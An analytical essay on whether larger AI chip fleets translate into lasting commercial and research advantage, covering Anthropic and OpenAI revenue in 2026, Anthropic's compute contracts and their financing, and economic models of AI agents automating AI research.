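Annualised revenue is even less reliable, because each company chooses its own way of calculating it. OpenAI combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), another Wall Street Journal article. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, writes that a figure of about $70 billion for OpenAI was later revised to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. Blake's site is minor, but $50 billion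 fits OpenAI's quarterly revenue much better, since four quarters at $10 billion total $40 billion and sales were rising.

### Chips as a ceiling on sales

These results are hard to square with the idea that the larger fleet wins the customers, but they are compatible with a weaker claim, that chips set a ceiling:

sales = whichever is smaller, what customers want to buy or what the chips set aside for them can serve

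Extra chips increase a company's sales only when it lacks the compute to meet demand. Anthropic seems to have been in that position for most of 2026. Its prospectus describes demand exceeding the available supply of compute. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter. Such capacity costs more than long-term contracts, and Anthropic buys it when demand exceeds what those contracts supply. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts compute costs at 58% of revenue in that quarter, or about $9.8 billion, so short-term capacity made up roughly half of the compute bill.

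The limit that compute places on revenue also rose quickly. If Anthropic's capacity grew at a steady rate from 1.4 gigawatts to 3.5 during 2026, it had grown only about 1.5-fold by the end of May. Annualised revenue had grown 5.2-fold by then, so each gigawatt brought in about 3.5 times as much as at the start of the year.

Several changes could have produced this. Anthropic restricted free use, charged more for some products and sold more to businesses, which pay for heavy use. It could also have served many more customers by moving chips from research, at the risk of falling behind with its next model. Tom's Hardware estimates that less than a third of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to research and development. By that estimate, at most about $3 billion of computing supported $16.3 billion of revenue.

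OpenAI divided its larger fleet differently, using a good part of it in 2026 to win users rather than revenue. It told investors in November that about 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of those who used it each week, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That leaves about 1.1 billion weekly users who paid nothing. In its April note, OpenAI had presented free access as a benefit of having more compute. Serving free users may well pay off later, since they see advertisements, which on the best day so far brought in revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year.

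### Better models, or better products

Customers may also have bought Claude because they thought it did their work better. According to PYMNTS, The Wall Street Journal credits Anthropic's lead in sales partly to its coding tool, Claude Code. Quartz reports that Anthropic's share of what American businesses spend on AI had climbed to 40% by April, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 27%. OpenAI's executives called this a "wake-up call" and moved people and chips towards coding and business customers.

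The timing of growth also supports this explanation. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, which users liked. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and the blogger thezvi blamed its models in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He wrote that users had disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He expected a strong fourth quarter because of Opus 5.5, which came out in late September. October's growth slightly supports his forecast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by 14% that month, from about $71 billion to $81 billion according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, after growing by an average of about 11% a month from June to September.

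OpenAI's growth then stalled, with annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own forecast. The Journal's sources put much of the blame on GPT-6.2, which users received less warmly. But GPT-6.2 can only be part of the explanation, because it came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the flat period began. OpenAI's fleet was presumably growing throughout, so more chips were not enough to raise its sales.

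Model quality depends partly on compute, however. Anthropic spent most of its compute on research, and part of that research produced the models that customers preferred. A supporter of the argument about chips could therefore say that Anthropic's fleet won customers by producing better models. But OpenAI's fleet was larger, so Anthropic's advantage would have come from how well it used its fleet.

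The gap between these two fleets is also small enough for other differences between the companies to outweigh it. With similar models and equal efficiency, OpenAI's 36% lead in power would let it do 36% more work, or create 17% more value if value grows as the square root of the work. Anthropic sold about 70% more than OpenAI, so the other differences between them, including products, prices and accounting, must have favoured Anthropic by a combined factor of about 2 to 2.3. By the same reasoning, a tenfold lead in chips would be worth at least a factor of 3, so the result for OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't show what would happen between a frontier developer and a small rival, or between the United States and China.

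Even the 1.36 ratio is uncertain, because it is based on two power figures from the end of 2025, one of them a rival's estimate, and doesn't account for differences between the chips. Both fleets then grew through 2026 at rates that neither company has published, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap was in the months when Anthropic took the lead.

### Customers turned away

If Anthropic was at its ceiling, some of the sales it missed may have gone to rivals. Hsu's switch is an example, but such losses were small compared with the growth in spending by customers who stayed. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total, even counting those who had cut back or left. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 in the past year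 rose from about 950 to more than 11,900.

These figures don't show how much more Anthropic would have sold with enough chips, but a survey of companies by the research firm Futurum suggests that it was still turning work away in the autumn. The technology analyst Nick Patience published the results on 19 November. Among companies using Claude, 62% had had work slowed or blocked by usage limits or a lack of capacity in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini.

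This is the best support in the comparison for what OpenAI claimed in April. Google owns the most chips of the three, and Anthropic had the smallest fleet at the end of 2025, so complaints were more common where the fleet was smaller. But the survey doesn't control for the type of work. Claude is especially popular for coding agents, and a company that runs agents all day will reach a limit on any service sooner than one that drafts emails. A blocked task also doesn't always mean a lost sale, because a customer can wait an hour or pay for a higher limit.

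OpenAI's customers also faced usage limits. In late August the company restored a five-hour cap, which it had removed earlier in the summer, for ChatGPT Plus subscribers on some products, according to The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026). In November it corrected a billing error that had undercharged most GPT-6.2 users. Gupta, in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, reports that after the correction subscribers would reach their limits 40% faster on the Astra version and 25% faster on Sol. Such limits ration chips, but they also push heavy users towards more expensive plans, so a company may set them even when it has spare capacity.

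A company that buys ahead of demand to avoid such limits risks paying for chips that no customer needs, the mistake Amodei warned of in December 2025. OpenAI will be in that position if its sales stay flat, because it has signed up for about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Its operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue. Anthropic now runs the same risk after a year of buying to catch up. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company has committed to billions of dollars of compute while its customers can leave at any time.

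## Renting chips from rivals: Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic rents nearly all its chips, and several of its suppliers sell competing models. Its contracts therefore test the fourth step of the argument about chips, that rivals cannot soon catch up by buying chips, renting them or making do with fewer. If a developer with a good model can always rent the chips it lacks, a large fleet earns its owner money but gives it little lasting power over competitors.

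### What a compute contract promises

A developer can rent a few chips by the hour, but to get hundreds of thousands it has to sign a contract that lasts years. Anthropic's contract with Amazon runs for ten years, twice the usual length, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic also has a 20-year lease on a data centre, starting in 2027.

Most of Anthropic's large contracts require it to spend a minimum sum whether or not it uses the chips. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in a confidential draft of its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. Similar terms apply to Amazon, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on the draft.

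The supplier gets a predictable income, which it can borrow against to build the data centre. In return, the customer gets a claim on capacity that often doesn't exist yet. Nscale, a British cloud company founded in 2024, agreed to provide Anthropic with 460 megawatts of computing capacity in West Virginia from late 2027, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power*. A developer can therefore owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power and still turn customers away while it waits for that capacity.

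### What Anthropic signed

Anthropic's larger commitments began in October 2025, when it agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, which it expected to bring more than a gigawatt online by the end of 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*). In April 2026 it expanded its contracts with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier. In a statement published by GIC, a Singaporean state investor, Anthropic put the new capacity at up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and 5 gigawatts of TPUs from Google and Broadcom. Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025.

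Little of that was available quickly. Epoch AI reports that Amazon aimed to have 1 gigawatt running in 2026, and the investment firm InterCapital (2026) expected Broadcom to supply about 3.5 gigawatts between 2027 and 2031. In May Anthropic found capacity already running at the Colossus data centres of SpaceX, whose AI arm develops the Grok models.

The table combines the amounts in Anthropic's later filings with the terms in the September draft. The four cloud figures come from Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion*, the Nscale and Lambda figures from Patience, and the Broadcom figure from CNA.

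| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased chips) | about $161 billion | five-year leases | neither side can cancel unless the other defaults |
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays for any shortfall in use |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays for any shortfall in use |
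| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Anthropic can leave only if Microsoft breaches the contract |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | six years, from late 2027 | depends on financing that Nscale has yet to find |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | until 2034 | Anthropic may terminate it |

In the amended prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic put its total contractual obligations at $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). This excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that it may pay under arrangements without fixed sums. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives a slightly later total of $900.9 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030.

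Earlier totals were much lower. Reuters counted $518 billion across six partners in the September draft, about 80% of which Anthropic had to pay regardless of use. MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion in late October, after Anthropic left the total blank in its first public filing (International Business Times, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026). The three totals include different contracts, so the increase overstates how much Anthropic signed in those weeks.

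Patience puts the payments due within 12 months at $70 billion, nearly twice the annual rate at which Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, its share in that quarter, Anthropic will need about $120 billion of revenue over those 12 months. That is roughly 50% more than its annualised revenue of $81 billion at the end of October.

Anthropic could keep paying for a while even if its growth stopped. Half of $900.9 billion, spread over the four and a quarter years from October 2026 to the end of 2030, is about $106 billion a year. *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (UA.News, 2026), a summary of a Fortune article, reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September. Its listing on 19 November raised about $81 billion more. Together these would cover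 about two years of payments with no revenue. But most of the money came from investors. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.57 billion and its financing $110.74 billion (Waters, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026). The company would have trouble raising as much again if its sales stalled.

### Why SpaceX rented out Colossus

SpaceX disclosed the terms of the Colossus lease in its prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came into service. Either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice, so only the next three months of payments, or $3.75 billion, are certain at any time, although newspapers described the deal as worth nearly $45 billion.

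For that money Anthropic gets all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Within about two months, Colossus 1 alone added about a quarter to the 1.19 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. This is the best evidence from Anthropic's case that a developer can overcome a compute shortage by renting chips.

It may have paid a large premium, as Epoch AI suggests. The price per chip depends on the unpublished size of the share in Colossus 2:

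1. A year has 8,760 hours, so 300,000 H100e provide about 2.6 billion chip-hours.
2. If Anthropic received little more than Colossus 1, $15 billion a year comes to about $5.70 per H100e-hour.
3. If its share of Colossus 2 was as large as Colossus 1, the price was about $2.85.
4. The April price of $4.08 an hour for a Blackwell chip comes to about $1.60 per H100e-hour, if the chip counts as 2.5 H100e.

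On these assumptions, Anthropic paid between 1.8 and 3.5 times the April price. Part of the difference could be due to further price increases by May, or to the value of getting so many linked chips at once.

Such prices largely explain why a competitor would rent out its chips. A chip is worth more to a developer whose customers are waiting for capacity than to one with fewer customers. Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue per dollar of compute in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware, so at that average rate $15 billion of compute would bring in about $31 billion. Additional compute may earn more or less than the average, but the revenue was plausibly enough to make both companies better off.

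SpaceX also gave up little of its ability to compete. It was training Grok 5 on Colossus 2, and the rent can pay for new chips. The Information cites an estimate by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, a year's rent of $15 billion buys 0.3 gigawatts. With recent Nvidia chips, that is roughly 360,000 H100e, more than all of Colossus 1. SpaceX must also pay for electricity and staff, though, and new capacity takes time to build. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors presumably liked the promised income.

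SpaceX evidently didn't regret the arrangement, as it signed further agreements with Anthropic up to October. These raised the possible total from $45 billion to $84.5 billion in the September draft, and then to $120.5 billion.

Amazon and Google have another reason to supply Anthropic, because they own part of it. Mint expected Google to hold about 13% after the listing and said Amazon's stake could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Both also take a share of the revenue from the Claude subscriptions and usage they resell, and Anthropic is a huge customer for their own chips. If Claude wins business from Google's Gemini, Google loses a sale but gains as a shareholder, reseller and chip supplier.

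Some of the rent Anthropic pays its suppliers comes from money they invested in it. Sandeep Rao, an analyst at the investment company Leverage Shares, describes these deals in *Bei Anthropic wird nach dem Börsengang abgerechnet* (2026). Google invested $20 billion in Anthropic in 2026, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $114.5 billion on Google's cloud by 2033. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Seven suppliers, including AMD and the memory maker Micron, then agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic shares at the listing price.

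### Suppliers who compete

In October 2026, *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly saw it as a competitor. *Хмарні партнерства Anthropic стають ще складнішими через конкуренцію* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article, traces the claim to The Wall Street Journal's reading of a draft prospectus. The press reports therefore share a single source, which Anthropic's lawyers wrote to warn investors of any risk the company might face.

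Anthropic warned that the three companies are at once its investors, customers, cloud providers, distributors and competitors, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. It also told investors that its business could suffer if suppliers cut off its compute or changed the price.

It is much less certain that rivalry caused the shortage. Between the September draft and the November amendment, Anthropic's commitment to Google rose from $111.1 billion to $121.3 billion and its commitment to Microsoft from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion, so both were willing to sell it more. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, blamed a "huge shortage of the power and labour" at a Group of 20 event in September. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also need chips for their own models and other customers, and Anthropic could not easily tell whether a cloud company was serving itself first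 in a shortage or trying to hold back a rival.

Anthropic has tried to limit the harm if any one supplier refuses to provide computing capacity. Its software divides work among Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia's and AMD's processors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for only 31% of its obligations. Under its Anthropic Direct plan, partners provide land, power and data centre operations, and Anthropic leases the chips itself. This reduces its dependence on competitors' clouds, but many of the leased chips are TPUs, which Google also uses for its own models.

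Smaller suppliers have no competing models, but they are less certain to deliver. Lambda, an American cloud company, missed a lease deadline, which gives Anthropic the right to end their $34.9 billion contract. Lambda was to provide the computing from a Texas site that the former bitcoin miner Hut 8 is building. Nvidia holds the lease on the site, sells Lambda its chips and owns part of Lambda, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal*. Nscale, another supplier, has yet to raise the money its contract depends on. Together the two contracts are about 9% of Anthropic's commitments, so losing both would not stop its growth. But Nscale's capacity was due within about a year, and Anthropic would have to replace it during a shortage.

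Nvidia has made it harder for such companies to recover. It paused parts of a programme that offered to support small cloud providers' debts in return for a share of their revenue. In November it said its support would be "disciplined and selective" and would apply only once a provider had its own financing and working capacity, which rules out any company that needs Nvidia's support to raise money.

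### Will lenders pay for it?

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic to test whether developers can borrow on the scale they need. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme to build American data centres. By August 2026 Epoch AI had found nearly $50 billion of debt financing the programme, and lenders had arranged much of it before Anthropic's sales rose sharply.

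The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. Anthropic did not borrow it. The financing works as follows.

1. Investors led by the American firm Apollo lend to a company that exists only for this deal.
2. That company buys the TPUs in about 16 stages as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors, with interest.
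4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. It then covers what the holders of $30 billion of the debt are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

Investors in the remaining $4.5 billion have no such protection and get repaid last. They charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on $24 billion of the protected debt. Broadcom's promise could be worth at most that difference of 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on the $24 billion, because the protected investors also get repaid first.

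Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them and supply Anthropic with computing power, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with that promise, the debt for one of these sites, Lake Mariner, carries 7.75% interest, perhaps because construction could run late.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers' compute. Anthropic's financing supports this, but lenders relied heavily on the suppliers. Broadcom or Google backed everything except the $4.5 billion, about 9% of the total. A developer without supplier guarantees might have raised far less money or paid much more for it.

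A later deal suggests that lenders are accepting more of the risk. In October, several banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom will make up the difference between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the debt. If $10 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $4 billion, Broadcom would pay $3.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion, or 27.5% of the debt. Under the earlier deal, lenders would have lost only 13% if the equipment had sold for the same fraction of the debt.

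Broadcom takes on further risk because Anthropic may cover its lease payments with up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash. Broadcom could then end up lending Anthropic the rent for Broadcom's own equipment. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest. If Anthropic misses revenue targets, the rate rises to 13%, and Broadcom can exchange the notes for shares at 15% below the market price. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, warned that such guarantees can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system.

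The stockbroker New Street Research is also optimistic. CNA's *New Street starts Anthropic coverage with 'buy' rating* (2026) reports that the broker expects Anthropic to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, 17 of them already under contract, and to need its own capital for only about a fifth of the new capacity. The forecast assumes revenue rises from $53 billion in 2026 to $505 billion in 2030.

The Information argues the opposite, that capital has become the main bottleneck in building AI data centres, based on a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Both views can be right about different companies. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield around 15%, and Nscale can't yet finance a contract with one of the fastest-growing customers in the industry. Lenders restrict small chip owners much more than they restrict Anthropic.

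### Developer, owner or lender

While chips are scarce, the owners of working ones have the most power, so SpaceX could charge a high price and keep the right to take its chips back after three months. *Anthropic's IPO dreams may be eclipsed by the cloud* (2026), an opinion article by Patience in The Business Times, argues that Microsoft, Google and Amazon hold the real power because they profit whichever model a customer uses. Patience thinks they have "considerable say" over Anthropic's costs because they own most of its capacity.

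The chips' owners also depend on Anthropic. Amazon built a data centre in Indiana exclusively for it, filled with Amazon's own chips. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA considers TPUs harder to rent to someone else than Nvidia's processors, because fewer customers can use them. If Anthropic could not pay, its suppliers would be left with chips that few others want and Anthropic shares that had lost much of their value. Corey Quinn, an economist who specialises in cloud spending, is almost certain that Anthropic and Amazon will renegotiate their ten-year contract long before it ends. Anthropic would probably have more influence in those talks than the contract's terms suggest.

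A glut would also hurt Anthropic because it would still owe the agreed sums, while a competitor without such contracts could rent newer chips for less. The SpaceX lease is the main exception, since Anthropic could leave it within three months.

Lenders have the least influence as long as Anthropic grows. They compete to lend to it, and Broadcom and Google have promised to cover much of the loss if it fails. If its sales stalled or lenders lost confidence in AI companies generally, Anthropic would have trouble financing chips for 2028 and beyond, though it could keep using those it already leases.

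The fourth step therefore fails at least partly for Anthropic in 2026. Renting brought it close to parity with OpenAI, but it paid heavily and remained short of chips. Few other developers could do the same. The Colossus lease costs more than three times Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and SpaceX would probably not have reserved so much capacity for a customer with a similar model but little money. SpaceX also cannot use the chips it rents to Anthropic for Grok. Renting moves chips to the developers who earn the most from them, so the use of the world's chips can become more concentrated even if their ownership does not.

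## AI agents doing AI research: can a fleet rebuild a lead in models?

A developer that rents enough chips to match its rivals must still keep its model as good as theirs. The fifth step of the argument is that a developer with a larger fleet can use it to renew its advantage, and the most direct way would be to have AI agents do AI research. If more agents produced better models sooner, a lead in chips would become a lead in models, and the argument's starting assumption that models become similar would no longer hold.

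### A million copies on 6% of the chips

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a fictional company that automates its research and builds superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) estimated that such a company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of its AI agent, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

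1. The world has 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, ten times as many as in March 2025.
2. The leading company uses 15 to 20% of them, which gives it an average of 15 million in the last quarter.
3. It spends 6% of that on running research agents. This comes to 0.9 million H100e, which Dean rounds to 1 million.
4. It runs the agents on a special inference chip that does the arithmetic of 100 H100s and reads memory as fast as 200. The million H100e then consist of 10,000 such chips, with the memory bandwidth of 2 million H100s.
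5. By then the best model has shrunk to about 2 trillion weights, and the chips can run 600,000 copies of it at 430 tokens a second each.

Dean assumes humans think at about ten words a second, so 430 tokens a second is a little over 40 times as fast. His summary describes a million copies running at 500 words a second, about twice as much work as his table shows.

A company can use the same chips to run very many copies of a model or very fast ones, but not both. In Dean's example for a larger model, 1,000 of the special chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. If every ten chips serve only ten copies, the 1,000 chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each, and total output is about a fifteenth as large.

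Some of these inputs can now be compared with estimates by Epoch AI:

| Input for 2025 | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips at the end of the year | 18 million H100e | about 20 million sold |
| Leading company's chips | 1 million H100e on average | OpenAI rose from about 0.4 to 1.7 million |
| Leading company's compute bill | $12.5 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Share of compute serving customers | 30% | about half |

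Dean's forecast of the number of chips has held up well. To have 15 million H100e in late 2027, OpenAI would have to expand its fleet about 3.1-fold a year from the end of 2025, and its stated plans for 2027 imply roughly that rate. The forecast of how the chips would be divided has been less accurate so far. Dean expected the share serving customers to fall to 13% by the end of 2027, as the company kept its best models for its own use. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024.

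The later steps remain guesses. Dean called his split of compute a best guess rather than an informed forecast. Nobody has built the special chip, and the same 6% would do half as much work on chips with the H100's balance of arithmetic and memory speed. The forecast also assumes part of the feedback it describes, because the smaller model depends on AI agents having already made AI far more efficient.

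### What the laboratories report

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company examined internal records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human). At AL4, the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, 26% of the work was at this level, up from less than 1% in February. At AL3, the AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none reached AL5.

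According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, about 30,000 agents were working at any time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Dean forecasts that 300,000 copies will be at work in early 2027. Anthropic would have to double its number of agents about every three months to reach a million by the end of 2027.

Its agents also work much more slowly than Dean's. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from these 30,000 agents, each agent took one action about every 80 seconds on average. A monitoring system checks every action before the agent carries it out, and the check usually takes seconds. This barely slows today's agents, but an agent that writes 500 words a second would spend much of its time waiting.

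Running the agents takes few chips. If 30,000 agents each wrote 100 tokens a second continuously, they would need about 13,500 H100e at the rate Corvino used for business customers, or about 1% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. Agents that reread long records would need more chips, and the experiments they start could need far more.

OpenAI has reported a steeper rise. In July it said the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). It didn't give the actual figure, but the share must have started below 1%, because it can't now exceed 100%. Dean had expected agents to use 3% of all compute in 2025, or about 6% of research compute if research took half. OpenAI was therefore well below his forecast when the six months began, though it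 may have caught up since.

A chart from OpenAI that Willison (2026) reproduced shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Most of the rise came after late July. Willison guessed that employees gained access around then to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

The laboratories produced all these figures themselves. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, describes the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access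 comparable to that of its employees.

Even an accurate index would leave the main question open, because it would measure the share of work that AI leads, not how much faster the work goes. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose other measures, such as the share of a laboratory's research spending that goes to capital. They also ask whether automation speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up work on the models. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in a sample week in July.

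For rebuilding a lead in models, the chips a developer uses for research matter more than its whole fleet. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, and the estimate for early 2026 was more than two-thirds. If Anthropic used two-thirds of its chips for research at the end of 2025 and OpenAI used half, Anthropic had about 0.8 million H100e for research and OpenAI had about 0.87 million. OpenAI's lead in research chips would then have been only about 10%, much smaller than its lead in total chips.

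### Ten times the agents, less than ten times the research

Copies of one model are especially likely to duplicate one another's work. Economists allow for this with a standard formula, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI:

new improvements per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, human or artificial. A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer can train an equally good model with half the computing power. The exponent λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

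With ten times the agents, a developer finds 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times as many improvements if λ is 0.4, and 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as many if λ is 0.8. Both values of λ are illustrative, since nobody knows λ for AI agents.

The lead doesn't keep growing at that pace, because the developer in front reaches the harder improvements first. In the formula, a lasting tenfold lead in researchers produces an eventual lead of 10^(λ/β) in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimate λ/β at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The table applies this to two developers who start level, triple their effort every year and never copy each other, when one of them has ten times the researchers:

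| | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| New improvements at the start | 2.5 times the rival's | 6.3 times the rival's |
| Lead in efficiency after one year | 2.9-fold | 5.8-fold |
| Lead in efficiency in the long run | 10-fold | 10-fold |

Epoch AI's index of ability rises by about 6.5 points each time effective computing power grows 2.7-fold. A tenfold lead in efficiency is therefore worth about 15 points, or one year of progress at the recent pace.

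Some research steps also have to wait for others. At Anthropic, people now review code more slowly than Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If agents do 80% of a project ten times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, the project finishes only 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only five times as fast.

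Agents also compete with experiments for chips. An agent can suggest a thousand changes to a training method in an afternoon, but testing each one means training a model. Dean expected this to limit research, and he projected that in late 2027 experiments would use 35% of the company's compute, nearly six times as much as the agents.

Cunningham and colleagues treat research effort as a mixture of people, agents and experiments, each weighted by its share of spending. If agents account for a tenth of spending, ten times as many agents multiply research effort by only 10^0.1, an increase of about 26%. Ten times as many chips would raise it more, because they can run experiments as well as agents. An earlier estimate put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If chips account for the other two-thirds, a developer with ten times the chips and the same staff would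 have 10^(2/3), or 4.6, times the research effort. Its eventual lead would be about 10 points on the index, or eight months of progress.

Economists have tried to measure whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments, but the results are inconclusive. If extra researchers can't, agents will speed up research less than you would expect from their number, which weakens the feedback. But a rival with few chips also couldn't use clever agents to make up for the experiments it can't run, so the owner of the larger fleet would keep more of its lead.

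### How strong the feedback has to be

So far the calculation leaves out the main reason to expect a runaway lead, which is that a better model is also a better researcher. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the hypothesis that fully automated AI research would set off a feedback loop, in which each model quickly builds a better one. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the loop by multiplying three numbers:

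strength = return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency

Progress speeds up without any more people or chips if the product of three numbers is above 1. These are the return to research (λ/β, or about 1), the fractional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher, and the 6.5 from Epoch AI's index. The increase in research effort must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

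Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point gain in a model's score raises productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seemed to be getting stronger.

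The 9% could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2 to 4% per point. But the 9% is an average over 16 points, so it would not show a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last 10 of those points, the figure for them would be about 15%, right at the threshold.

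A loop below the threshold still enlarges a lead. With a strength of 0.59, which corresponds to 9%, a lead of one point produces another 0.59 points, which produce another 0.35, and so on. The total approaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.59), or 2.4 points. The same rule gives the eventual lead from a tenfold fleet, which would be 10 points without the loop:

| Extra research effort per index point | Strength of the loop | Eventual lead from a tenfold fleet |
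|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 10 points |
| 5% | 0.33 | 15 points |
| 9% | 0.59 | 24 points |
| 12% | 0.78 | 45 points |
| above 15% | above 1 | no limit |

At 9%, a fleet ten times as large would eventually put its owner about 19 months ahead at the recent pace, as long as nobody copied its methods and it kept its tenfold lead in chips. For OpenAI and Anthropic, whose research fleets differed by about 10%, the same calculation gives a lead of one point, or less than a month. Differences between their researchers could easily outweigh that.

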